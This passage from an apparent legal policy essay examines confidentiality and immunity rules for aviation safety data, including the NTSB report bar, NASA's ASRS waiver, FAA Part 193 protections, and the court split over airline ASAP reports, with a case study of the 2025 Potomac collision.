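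This reading can deprive plaintiffs of evidence about what a manufacturer knew, as well as a second opinion on causation. A Board report on an earlier crash may help to prove that the manufacturer knew of a hazard, and the Ninth Circuit wanted to preserve the same kind of proof in *Dowling*. The Tesla plaintiffs had a substitute because Bloom let them show that the company had notice by using a report from the federal road-safety regulator that covered 211 frontal collisions. The broad reading would hurt plaintiffs more where no other agency has collected similar evidence.

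### Cockpit recordings, investigators and prosecutors

Section 1154(a) of title 49 of the U.S. Code gives cockpit recordings a separate protection that works as a qualified privilege. Litigants normally get only the parts of the transcript that the Board publishes. To obtain the recording, a party must convince a judge, after in camera review, that the available transcript is not enough for a fair trial and that the recording is necessary. Judges can release unpublished parts of the transcript on a similar showing, but only if the recording itself is unavailable. The parties can use any such material only in that case, and courts can admit it into evidence only under seal. Congress extended the protection to still images from cockpit video in 2018.

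National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators can testify about what they found but not about what they think caused the accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) explains that the Board relies heavily on its investigators' opinions, so their expert testimony could bring the Board's views into court indirectly, and that testifying would take up staff time. Litigants must find expert witnesses outside the Board. When Conlon decided the Sioux City case, NTSB employees could testify only by deposition, and could refresh their memories from their own factual reports but not from the Board's report.

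Section 1154(b) applies only to civil actions for damages, so it does not protect anyone from prosecution. The NTSB's own rules limit its part in criminal cases. Under a regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Testimony in Federal, State, or local criminal investigations and other proceedings*, employees need the General Counsel's approval to testify and may give only factual evidence.

In June 2025 the agency also published a policy on sending cases to prosecutors, in response to a presidential order about criminal penalties for breaking regulations. The NTSB's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement* (2025) tells staff to consider four factors, among others:

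- the harm or risk that the alleged offence caused;
- what the suspect stood to gain;
- whether the suspect had specialised knowledge or a licence in the industry;
- evidence of whether the suspect knew that the conduct was unlawful.

This guidance does not change any binding rule and gives suspects no enforceable rights. Pilots and mechanics will often have the licences and expertise that the third factor mentions. Talking to an NTSB investigator does not qualify them for the penalty relief available for some incident reports to NASA.

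### Who pays for the bar

Victims pay for some of the same work twice, once as taxpayers and again when they hire experts to prove what the NTSB has already found. They also have to wait. *DC Circuit Court Rules NTSB Crash Investigation Findings Not Subject to Judicial Review* (Green and Pounian, 2016) points out that investigations can last more than two years, while the deadline for suing may be approaching. Green and Pounian are lawyers at a firm that represents crash victims, including victims of the January 2025 collision over the Potomac River. In an example from Rosa, lawyers alleged that they had asked in December 2011 for records of a November 2010 crash, and the NTSB said the request did not reach the top of its waiting list until June 2013.

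Repealing the bar would remove only part of this cost. The hearsay rules would still exclude many statements in Board reports, and judges are often unwilling to sort through them. Rosa notes that the judge in the Deepwater Horizon oil-spill litigation excluded a presidential commission's report for this reason, even though it qualified as a public record. Plaintiffs can also save some money under the present law by using the Board's factual reports. After a 2012 train derailment in New Jersey released toxic chemicals, a plaintiff relied on the NTSB's factual reports instead of calling an expert and won $500, though the judge had to go through disputed passages line by line during the trial.

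The party system is harder to defend because the companies that help the NTSB examine the wreckage are often the ones that victims will sue, and victims get no comparable early access. RAND's *Safety in the Skies*, a study of the NTSB, concluded that the system works well under most circumstances but has inherent conflicts of interest that may threaten an investigation's integrity. Parties must certify that they are taking part to assist the NTSB, but the form they sign acknowledges that they may eventually use facts from the investigation in litigation.

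In *Chiron*, the D.C. Circuit gave the usual defense of inviting manufacturers but not victims, which is that companies suspected of causing an accident know their products and can learn how to make them safer, while victims seldom have technical information to offer. This justifies inviting the manufacturer but does not explain why an expert chosen by the victims could not observe. The court's better argument was that the NTSB should not become a source of evidence for private litigants. Admitting more observers with a stake in a lawsuit could increase that risk.

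The bar gives victims some protection from the party system. In a passage Bloom quoted in the Tesla case, a New Jersey federal judge warned that litigants would have "too great a motive" to influence the Board's reports if they could use them in court. Victims have also invoked the bar against manufacturers, as in Olympic Air and in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Lidle et al v. Cirrus Design Corporation* (2010), where the plaintiffs asked the court to strike a manufacturer's references to NTSB findings. But the protection is incomplete. Green and Pounian observe that parties help develop the factual findings, which courts admit.

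Families also cannot challenge a mistaken report in court. The pilot Georgina Joshi and four passengers died in a 2006 crash in Indiana, and the NTSB blamed Joshi for flying too low. Engineers hired by her father concluded that she had been avoiding another plane. He sued the FAA and obtained a settlement despite the NTSB's finding, but the NTSB would not change it. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that it could not review the finding because the finding had no legal consequences, partly because a report that nobody can use in a damages suit does not determine anyone's rights. Such a report may still harm a reputation.

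The bar is meant to prevent the NTSB's findings from effectively deciding a question that belongs to the court when no one has cross-examined the Board's members. This happened in a 2017 Mississippi pipeline case described by Rosa. Neither side mentioned the statute, and the court overlooked it and excluded an expert because the expert's conclusions differed from the NTSB's.

The case for the bar is weaker when it rests on candour. In 1951 the agency told the D.C. Circuit that confidentiality encouraged frank disclosure, but Atwood reports this as a belief, with no measurements to support it. Nobody appears to have measured the bar's effect on candour since. A before-and-after comparison would be difficult because Congress introduced the bar, public reports and subpoena power together in 1934.

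The bar may also do little to protect witnesses. It covers the Board's report, but investigators can include what witnesses told them in factual reports, which go into the public docket. Even if hearsay rules keep a mechanic's admission from the jury, the mechanic's employer, the FAA and prosecutors can read it.

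## Waiving penalties for aviation workers who report incidents

A mechanic who reports a mistake to NASA before it causes an accident can often avoid punishment, but one who admits a mistake to an accident investigator gets little protection. NASA, which does aviation research as well as spaceflight, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. The system collects voluntary reports of errors and hazards from pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who uses American airspace. The FAA, which can fine these people or suspend their licences, pays for most of the system, but NASA tells it who filed a report only when the report concerns a crime or an accident.

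### One report, from filing to waiver

Suppose a private pilot steers around a thunderstorm, misreads the chart and flies through a corner of restricted airspace. A controller sees the plane on radar and tells the FAA. That evening the pilot works out what happened and describes it on NASA's form.

The pilot's name and contact details go on an identification strip. Under the FAA's current policy, set out in the advisory circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks the report for crimes and accidents. It would send a report of a crime, with the name still attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA, and would send a report of an accident, also with the name, to the NTSB and the FAA. This report describes neither, so it goes to an analyst with experience in flying or air traffic control. Reynard, then the system's director, explains in *The Acquisition and Use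 of Incident Data* that analysts may phone the reporter with questions but may not contact anyone else to check the story.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the report, even replacing the airport with "ZZZ" in the database. This is a running joke among pilots, according to *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

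Meanwhile the FAA investigates what the controller saw. It cannot use the NASA report, but the radar data and the controller's account may be enough to establish a violation. The pilot then produces the dated strip. The FAA regards filing as a sign of "a constructive attitude", and it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if the case meets four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
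2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
3. In the five years before the incident, no FAA enforcement action had found that the person broke aviation law or regulations.
4. The person can prove that a written report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the person learned of it or should have.

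Under the circular, the third condition depends on whether the FAA has found a violation by the person in the past five years, not on how many reports or waivers the person has had. A pilot with no such finding could file a report every month and still qualify. A pilot whom the FAA fined three years ago would not qualify, even without ever having filed a report. People often misstate this condition. Dyer, in *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy*, writes that a person can use the immunity only once every five years. That is roughly right in practice because the FAA still records a violation when it waives the penalty, and that finding blocks another waiver for five years.

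### What binds the FAA

The pilot has two protections. The stronger is the FAA regulation *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (14 CFR 91.25), which bars the agency from using ASRS reports "or information derived therefrom" in any enforcement action, except information about accidents or crimes. It was still in force in February 2026. The other protection, the waiver of fines and suspensions, appears only in the advisory circular, which disclaims "the force and effect of law". The FAA could narrow the waiver without asking Congress, as it did in 1979.

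Reynard calls the ban on use "use immunity" and the waiver of penalties "transactional immunity", and thinks a reporting system could conceivably start without the waiver but not without the ban.

Neither protection is a statutory privilege or binds private plaintiffs. Someone injured in the incident could still sue and demand any copy of the report the pilot kept, but would have more trouble getting the report from NASA, which no longer knows whose it is. The regulation and the circular also don't stop an airline from disciplining its own pilots.

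Filing a report takes a pilot little time. It gives the FAA nothing to use against the pilot, and the receipt helps if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. A prudent pilot will therefore file after any flight on which they might have broken a rule. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, violators who confess to the regulator pay a reduced fine, whereas pilots covered by the waiver pay no fine and confess to an agency that cannot punish them. The waiver also weakens the incentive to be careful, though the first and third conditions limit this effect by excluding deliberate violations and recent offenders.

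### Reports that stay inside the airline

When NASA strips names from reports, it also removes the information an airline would need to retrain a particular crew. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to their own company instead, under an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA. Representatives of all three review the reports and try to agree on a response, such as extra training. In exchange for the report, the FAA gives the employee limited immunity from punishment. Because the FAA takes part in the review, the employee has to trust the agreement instead of relying on anonymity.

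NASA's *ASRS*, a paper from the early 2000s promoting its own reporting system, lists several weaknesses of company programmes. Employees may withhold information because of legal and financial liability, and companies may suppress information that makes them look bad. Other airlines may never learn of a hazard, although most ASAP programmes support sharing their data with ASRS. Gilbert (2023), in *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs*, reported that the FAA was still publicising the protection decades after these programmes began. The FAA's promise covers enforcement, while separate rules determine whether plaintiffs or the public can obtain ASAP reports.

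### Immunity for near misses, 1956 to 1971

The government changed the protection for reporters several times before ASRS existed. In 1956 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, invited pilots to report near mid-air collisions. It promised to keep their identities secret and not to use their reports for enforcement, but it could still punish them on other evidence. This protection was similar to today's ban on using reports for enforcement, but it did not include today's waiver of penalties. The FAA's *Special Civil Air Regulation SR-416A* (1959) ended the programme because further reports would be "merely repetitious". Pilots evidently reported without a waiver, though the order gives no count.

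The FAA then began to investigate near misses individually and could recommend punishment. By the end of 1967, it believed that fear of enforcement was stopping people from reporting many incidents and that the reports it received were less informative as a result. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) offered much broader protection from January 1, 1968. If anyone reported a near miss, the FAA would take no action against any person involved, even if its investigation found a violation.

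The FAA planned the offer as a one-year study. Its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) explains that it extended the immunity to the end of 1971 to measure the effect of changes prompted by the first year's findings. *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) confirmed that the immunity had ended on December 31, 1971. The agency still wanted reports and promised that its response to them would be "positive rather than disciplinary".

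Eisenbraun's law-journal comment *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980) states that reports "fell dramatically" after the FAA revoked the immunity, until the programme produced nothing useful. This would be strong evidence for penalty immunity if the comment gave counts from before, during and after the immunity, but it gives none. It relies on testimony at a 1979 congressional hearing where most witnesses were defending a similar waiver. It also says the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, whereas the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four. And the FAA cancelled its postage-free reporting form on the day the immunity ended, so reporting became less convenient as well as riskier. Reports probably did fall, but the size and cause of the fall are uncertain.

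### From the FAA to NASA

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles Airport, killing 92 people. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. NASA recounts that the United pilots reported the incident through their company's new internal programme, which warned United's other pilots but had no way to warn TWA's. According to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, United had reported the incident, but the FAA said it did not know what to do with the information.

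The FAA launched a national reporting programme in the spring of 1975. It waived penalties for people who reported incidents and for others involved, except in cases of crimes, accidents, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Few people reported. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, attributed this to fear that the FAA would misuse the data. The near-miss study had added to the distrust. Eisenbraun reports that pilots' and other aviation groups believed the FAA had manipulated the study's data or left some out.

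The FAA therefore asked NASA to receive the reports, and ASRS opened on April 15, 1976. Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976), in *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, counted 1,464 reports in the system's first quarter. Witnesses told Congress that the volume of reports was about ten times that of the FAA's programme.

The increase in reports after the recipient changed is better evidence for a neutral custodian than the near-miss episode is for immunity. The waiver cannot explain the increase, because it stayed much the same. But two other steps by the FAA could each have increased reporting. It had persuaded the main organisations of pilots and controllers to recommend the new system to their members, and had agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes and models of aircraft out of the database.

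### The fight over immunity in 1979

Originally, if one person reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived action against everyone involved. The FAA also had to drop the case if it did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed.

In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced plans to abolish the waiver but keep reports confidential. Bond said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had blocked another 116, roughly one case in four. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA would lose little if ASRS collapsed, since its regional directors all said they had learned nothing significant from the reports.

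John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases and found that about 28% had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within 45 days, a problem that a small administrative change could fix. In another 40%, he found deficiencies in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. ASRS managers reported that only 175 of about 3,300 FAA queries matched a report on file, and that 21 of the matches involved deliberate acts or other matters that the waiver did not cover.

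Both sets of figures could be accurate, because they measure somewhat different things. Bond's show how often the waiver stopped the FAA from punishing an airline pilot, while the managers' show how often a report came up in an investigation of any kind. But Burton's analysis suggests that the FAA could have recovered many of its cases without abolishing the waiver.

The pilots' reaction showed how fragile their trust was. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association warned that nobody would give detailed information if the FAA could use it to "build a case." Bond had not proposed that, since the FAA still would not have seen the reports. Burton had worried that pilots who already distrusted the FAA might not notice the difference between losing immunity and losing anonymity.

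The two sides compromised, and the new terms took effect on July 1, 1979. The waiver now protected only the person who filed the report, who had to prove having filed it. The deadline for filing was extended from five days to ten. The FAA could finish its investigation and record a violation. At first, anyone with a previous violation since the programme began in 1975 was ineligible for the waiver, but the FAA later shortened this period to five years. In return for these limits, the FAA turned its promise not to use the reports into a regulation. Reynard thought the broader waiver would eventually have ended the programme, because the FAA also needed to enforce its rules.

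ASRS received more than 5,000 reports a year before the change. The annual number rose to about 32,000 by 1997, according to the conference paper *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, and to 94,302 in 2017, according to AOPA. This growth suggests that people will report without the blanket immunity that Bond attacked, but it does not show that they would report without any waiver, because careful pilots could still qualify for one.

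The new rules also inflated the count because each crew member now needed a separate receipt, whereas before 1979 one report could protect a whole crew. Air traffic has also grown, and airlines can now send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, so a report may reach ASRS without anyone separately deciding to file there.

People also file reports for reasons other than avoiding punishment. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports did not involve infractions, so the people who filed them had no obvious penalty to avoid, though some may have filed in case the FAA found an infraction.

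### What a count of reports can measure

People choose whether to file, so the number of reports depends on their motives as well as the number of incidents. NASA accepts that its reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. Around 1980, controllers at some facilities filed more reports about a display system they wanted the FAA to upgrade. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that this campaign ended with the controllers' strike of August 1981. A researcher who relied on the number of reports would have wrongly concluded that the hazard had grown and then disappeared.

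According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, less than 20% of submitted reports enter the database. The analysts cannot verify the accounts, and when several people describe one event, the number of reports exceeds the number of events.

The FAA had similar problems with the near-miss reports it collected separately from ASRS. After the government fired three-quarters of the controllers for striking in 1981, the FAA cited a falling number of near-miss reports as evidence that flying was still safe. According to *Aviation Safety* (Moore 1987), a study for Congress, a consumer group obtained the original field reports and found many that had never reached the FAA's database. The FAA then raised its count from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984, and near misses turned out to have been rising since the strike.

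In 1985 the FAA changed its procedures to capture every report, and recorded 777 near misses. There were 24 midair collisions that year, the second-lowest total in 20 years, and none involved an airliner. According to Moore, the FAA said that near-miss reports and collisions had no statistical correlation. The FAA had reason to play down a rising number, but *Near Mid-Air Collisions* (1989), from the GAO, Congress's audit office, also found the reports of limited use as a measure of safety. Pilots decide for themselves what counts as a near miss, and nobody knows how many they leave unreported.

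Without a correlation between reports and collisions, a jump in filings after a legal change is not good evidence that accidents fell. Reporting may still prevent collisions, since the number of reports could also rise because of more danger, more traffic or more willingness to report, and useful reports might keep the number of collisions down.

Tracing what happened after particular reports measures their value more directly. One night a pilot approaching Las Vegas was cleared to descend to 3,500 feet, then asked the controller at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. The pilot reported this to ASRS, which already had a similar report from someone else. Eisenbraun recounts that NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

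ASRS sent out 130 such alerts in its first quarter. Billings and colleagues had responses to 108 of them from the FAA and others, and in 70 cases the recipients were taking action. The reports led people to address hazards, but the figures don't show how many of those hazards the FAA would have found anyway, which was Bond's objection. They also don't show how many accidents were prevented. Reynard believed that the system had saved lives but conceded that it is "impossible to document a non-event".

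## Protecting safety data that aviation companies give the regulator

Removing names works for one pilot's account of one flight, but it works badly for the data that airlines collect on thousands of flights, because the FAA's experts need to question the airline's engineers about it. In the 1990s airlines analysed data from their flight recorders under a programme called Flight Operations Quality Assurance (FOQA). They let FAA staff inspect the results on company premises but not take anything away. The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) explained that once the data was in the agency's files, FOIA might require its release.

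In 1996, Congress added section 40123 to Title 49 of the U.S. Code. The section bars the FAA from disclosing safety or security information provided voluntarily, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". It also binds any agency that gets the information from the FAA. But the bar takes effect only after the head of the FAA has made certain findings.

### From findings to an order

The FAA's regulations, in Part 193 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in July 2001. As set out in eCFR's *What does it mean for the FAA to designate information as protected?*, the agency must find that:

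1. people provide the information voluntarily;
2. it concerns safety or security;
3. disclosure would discourage people from providing that type of information;
4. receiving it helps the FAA do its job;
5. withholding it is consistent with the FAA's safety and security responsibilities.

The FAA normally publishes a proposed order, takes comments and then issues a final order covering a whole programme, so companies know the terms before they submit information. Once the order is final, the FAA refuses FOIA requests for information submitted under the programme. It may share the information with another agency that shows a safety or security need and promises in writing to protect it. If the FAA receives a subpoena for the information, it contacts the company and releases the information only if they both agree or a court orders it.

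Part 193 permits some other disclosures. The FAA may publish summaries that omit the names of people and companies to explain why it is changing a rule. It may also disclose information to correct a dangerous condition that nobody has fixed, to support a criminal investigation or to respond to a security threat. The protection covers only information received through the programme, so Part 193 does not stop the FAA from telling the public the same thing if it learns it from its own inspectors or radar.

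Several news organisations commented on the proposed rule, and some commenters argued that the public needed to see how the government responded to safety concerns. The FAA agreed but said it would not get the information without protecting it. Others wanted the FAA to make reporting compulsory. It replied that companies under such a rule tend to report "exactly what is required and nothing more". The airlines did refuse to let FOQA data leave their offices, which supports the FAA's argument. The commenters still identified a weakness, because the FAA decides whether to keep the data secret, and the public might want to check how the FAA itself responded to the data.

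In 2012 Congress added a second protection, section 44735 of Title 49, which applies without findings or an order. It exempts material submitted voluntarily under several named programmes from release under FOIA, including FOQA data, safety management records and the ASAP reports that employees file with their airlines. It also covers analyses based on that material. The two sections overlap heavily, and both limit what the FAA may release.

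### Companies that report their own violations

The FAA also runs a Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which usually lets a company avoid a fine if it reports that it has broken a regulation. The immunity from penalties rests on FAA policy, while section 40123 provides confidentiality.

Suppose a repair station discovers it has been using an outdated inspection procedure for three months. Under the FAA's *Designation of Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program (VDRP) Information As Protected* (2022), the station's first notice describes the violation, how long it went undetected, and what the company immediately did to stop it. The company then submits a detailed report that lists the regulations it may have broken, explains why the violation was inadvertent, gives a schedule for a "comprehensive fix", and names the official responsible for that fix.

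If the FAA accepts the disclosure, the submission and the FAA's records of monitoring the repair are confidential. If it rejects the disclosure, they are no longer confidential, and the FAA may start an enforcement case and, where its policies allow, use the company's report as evidence. The same can happen if a company promises a fix and then does something else. The arrangement therefore rewards disclosure and repair, as in the heater example, except that a company can misjudge whether its disclosure will qualify and learn of the mistake only after the FAA has read it.

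Companies were using the programme before the FAA designated its records as protected, relying on a promise that the FAA would leave their names out of its central enforcement database. This made the agency's records less complete than it wanted. The FAA expected the designation to let it store the names without deterring companies from reporting. This smaller benefit is more plausible than the claim that the designation got companies to report in the first place.

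### The October 2026 order

On October 28, 2026, the FAA extended Part 193 to information that companies share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The team brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions, crew members and government agencies to look for hazards that affect more than one company. It grew out of the board that ran Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme that pools safety data from airlines and the FAA.

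Suppose an airline notices that its crews keep lining up with a taxiway instead of the runway at several airports. It can enter the problem in the U.S. Aviation Safety Team's registry. If the team confirms the hazard, it assigns a specialist group to propose remedies, which companies may adopt or ignore. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would protect the registry entry, supporting data, meeting minutes and preliminary risk analysis from public disclosure until the team approves their release in a safety campaign. Ryan reports that the final order covers safety reports, risk assessments and meeting records from participants outside the FAA, and that the protection can last indefinitely.

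The order also covers information about whether companies have carried out the recommended remedies. This helps the FAA learn which remedies work. The agency may release such information only in combined or anonymous form, so a passenger cannot find out from the FAA which airlines did nothing about the taxiway problem.

The protection does not apply to possible crimes, substance abuse, intentional falsification or reckless conduct, which the FAA's proposal defined as "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety". The proposal also excluded acts that a person knew to be illegal. Its last exclusion was much broader, covering reports that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Almost any mistake worth reporting could fit that description. The FAA has good reason to read the phrase narrowly, because participants would otherwise stop contributing, but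 a company's lawyer would still see the broad wording as a risk.

### When plaintiffs ask the airline instead

All these rules restrict the government. An injured passenger's lawyer can ask the airline, rather than the FAA, for an ASAP report if the airline has a copy, and two federal trial courts have disagreed about whether the airline may refuse.

American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, killing 159 people. In *In re Air Crash Near Cali* (1997), a federal judge in Florida gave American's ASAP reports a qualified common-law privilege. The judge reasoned that pilots had written the reports voluntarily and in confidence for a programme involving the FAA and the pilots' union, and that forcing the airline to disclose them could discourage pilots from writing more.

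A court ruled the opposite way in litigation over Comair Flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006 and crashed, killing 49 people. A magistrate judge ordered Comair to produce certain ASAP reports. Comair objected, and the FAA, Southwest Airlines and a pilots' union filed briefs supporting it, according to Insurance Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008). Judge Forester upheld the order in *In re Air Crash at Lexington, KY, August 27, 2006* (2008).

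Comair argued that Part 193 would be pointless if plaintiffs could get the same reports from the airline. According to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), Forester followed a 2005 ruling in Colorado and a 2007 ruling over the crash at Belle Harbor, New York. Both courts had held that the regulations restrict the FAA and give airlines no privilege. The reports also would not reach the general public, since the plaintiffs would receive them under a confidentiality order. Forester also declined to apply a common-law or self-critical analysis privilege. Comair had relied on *Cali* and on the age-discrimination suit in which American Airlines was allowed to withhold its consultants' safety reports, but both decisions predated the FAA's regulations.

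*Lexington* is the better reading of the statute. Section 40123 restricts only federal agencies, and Congress had shown decades earlier that it could write a rule about lawsuits when it barred the NTSB's accident reports from damages trials. The Supreme Court's refusal to create a privilege for university peer reviews also supports *Lexington*. *Cali* has the stronger policy argument, because a pilot deciding whether to admit a mistake will care little whether the plaintiff's lawyer gets the report from the FAA or from the airline.

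The pilots' union warned that the ruling could destroy ASAP nationwide. Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008) quotes Forester's reply that Comair's argument brought to mind "cymbals banging together very loudly". Forester was right that the programme would survive. Pilots were still filing reports in July 2023, when the FAA expanded its protection for ASAP information in *Amended Designation of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Information As Protected*. But the ruling may still have led pilots to file fewer reports or leave out the most damaging details.

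No federal appeals court appears to have settled the question. In 2013, plaintiffs suing over the 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York to overrule the airline's objections to producing its safety records. *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation*, written by lawyers for crash victims, maintains that important facts still often come to light first in discovery, despite the NTSB's public investigations. If so, a privilege for airlines could keep some safety information from the public as well as some evidence from victims.

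### What the data showed before the Potomac collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, which crossed the approach to runway 33. According to AIN's *Task Group* (2026), a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude had at most 75 feet of vertical clearance from a landing plane.

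The NTSB (2026) found in its final report that several data systems had contained signs of the danger. Price (2026), the head of the NTSB's safety data group, gave further counts in a presentation to the Board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*.

| Source | Encounters between planes and helicopters near the airport | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP reports from airline pilots | 85 reports of close calls, about 18 a year | February 2020 to October 2024 |
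| The FAA's automated risk-detection system | 390 a month within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 |
| The FAA's radar-based performance data | 65.6 a month within 1,000 feet, including 5.6 within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 |

Ground receivers also picked up about 15 collision-avoidance commands a month from cockpit systems within ten nautical miles of the airport, though that count does not separate out those caused by helicopters. In the radar data, 49% of helicopters on Route 4 exceeded its altitude limits at least once.

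The second row is the source of the 15,214 "close proximity events" that FlightGlobal and others reported in March 2025. Most were not near-collisions. A helicopter can legitimately pass within a mile of a plane if its pilot has the plane in sight, and the NTSB pointed out that there was no standard definition of "too close". The encounters within 500 feet are harder to explain this way, and they happened more than once a week.

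### Did secrecy hide the warning?

The argument against confidentiality is that the people who could have acted did not know about the danger. The Army took no part in ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. PSA Airlines did take part, but it could not see the FAA's radar-based counts, and it often reviewed collision-avoidance commands months after they occurred. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which is the best evidence in the investigation that sharing would have helped. Outsiders had even less chance to notice the problem, because ASAP reports were exempt from FOIA. A journalist or a member of Congress could not have used them to ask why pilots kept complaining about the same stretch of river.

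But the FAA had the information and did nothing effective with it. Its Air Traffic Organization, which runs the control towers, could use nearly all the systems. The automated one produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classed none of the reports as a near midair collision. The tower's own controllers had proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport after a near miss in 2013. They later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and it refused, saying that hotspots are for ground movements. Board member Michael Graham, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, was "just amazed about the amount of data" the organization had and apparently didn't use.

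The second argument is stronger because of where the data came from. Section 40123 covers information that outsiders voluntarily give the FAA. The 390 monthly encounters and the radar counts came from the FAA's own surveillance, so airlines' reluctance to share gave the agency no reason to keep them private. Even for the ASAP reports, Part 193 allowed the FAA to publish an anonymous summary or warn people who could correct the danger. The FAA did neither because these exceptions depend on the regulator noticing the hazard, and it had not.

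Secrecy still made the failure harder to catch. The hazard involved a route that the FAA had drawn and controllers it employed, so the agency was withholding evidence about itself. FAA's *Technical Operations Safety Action Program (T-SAP) and Air Traffic Safety Action Program* protects controllers' reports from public release, but the people who can punish controllers are their managers. Price told the Board, according to the Washington Examiner, that management often discouraged reports because they "made the facility look bad". The evidence is mixed, since controllers at the airport filed 520 reports between 2011 and 2023 and said they felt comfortable doing so. The Army's safety managers, by contrast, had no reports of near midair collisions in the area, and its pilots did not explain why.

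### Proposals to share the data and act on it

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. In a February 2026 letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of where such encounters happen. It also wanted the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near miss while the data was still available. The FAA could build the database from radar and other surveillance without publishing pilots' reports, which would let outsiders count the encounters without weakening pilots' incentive to report.

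Congress took up some of these ideas in the ALERT Act. The NTSB (2026) complained that month that the bill would leave out many of its recommendations. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's (2026) March version had sections on close encounters, on notifying the parties and analysing the data, and on the FAA's safety culture. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept these sections in the text it passed in April. In July the Board's chair, Homendy (2026), still insisted that all 50 recommendations be carried out.

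In November 2026, 20 months after the encounter counts became public, a National Academies committee reported on its examination of some 19,000 pages of FAA documents, which Congress had requested. Daleo (2026), in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National*, writes that the committee criticised the FAA for reacting to accidents instead of acting on the 2013 near miss and years of close-call data. The FAA has abandoned Route 4, but other hazards remain. Helicopter pilots' charts still tell them to expect an altitude from the tower, but AIN reports that the committee found controllers had assigned none over four days that November.

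## The medical peer-review privilege

State peer-review statutes stop injured patients from obtaining a hospital's reviews of its doctors, though licensing authorities can often read them. The rules for airlines' safety data, by contrast, restrict only the government.

In peer review, doctors judge a colleague's care. Committees of a hospital's medical staff decide who may treat patients there, examine deaths and complications, and can recommend that the hospital restrict or end a doctor's right to practise there. (Hospitals call this right "clinical privileges", which is unrelated to legal privilege.) Medicare and the main accreditation body both require hospitals to have such a system, according to *Hospital Quality Improvement* (Benson, Benson and Stein, 2016). The reviewers usually work alongside the doctor under review. In a survey cited in that paper, outside review made up less than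 1% of all peer review at 87% of hospitals.

A patient's lawyer might use reviewers' criticism of a doctor to win a malpractice suit, and a disciplined doctor might sue the reviewers over a damaged career. State privileges deal mainly with the patient's suit, and a federal immunity deals with the doctor's.

### A committee at work

In the spring of 1992, nurses at Alameda Hospital in California noticed that an anaesthetist was slurring his words on duty. The California Supreme Court called him Dr. A. in *Arnett v. Dal Cielo* (1996). One nurse found him asleep in a locked bathroom, had to shake him awake, and told him he was needed in surgery. He then went to surgery. A committee of the medical staff interviewed the nurse and later Dr. A., who admitted injecting himself with fentanyl from the hospital's supplies. He took two months' leave for treatment and returned in January 1993 under restrictions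 that included random urine tests and a review of every case within 24 hours.

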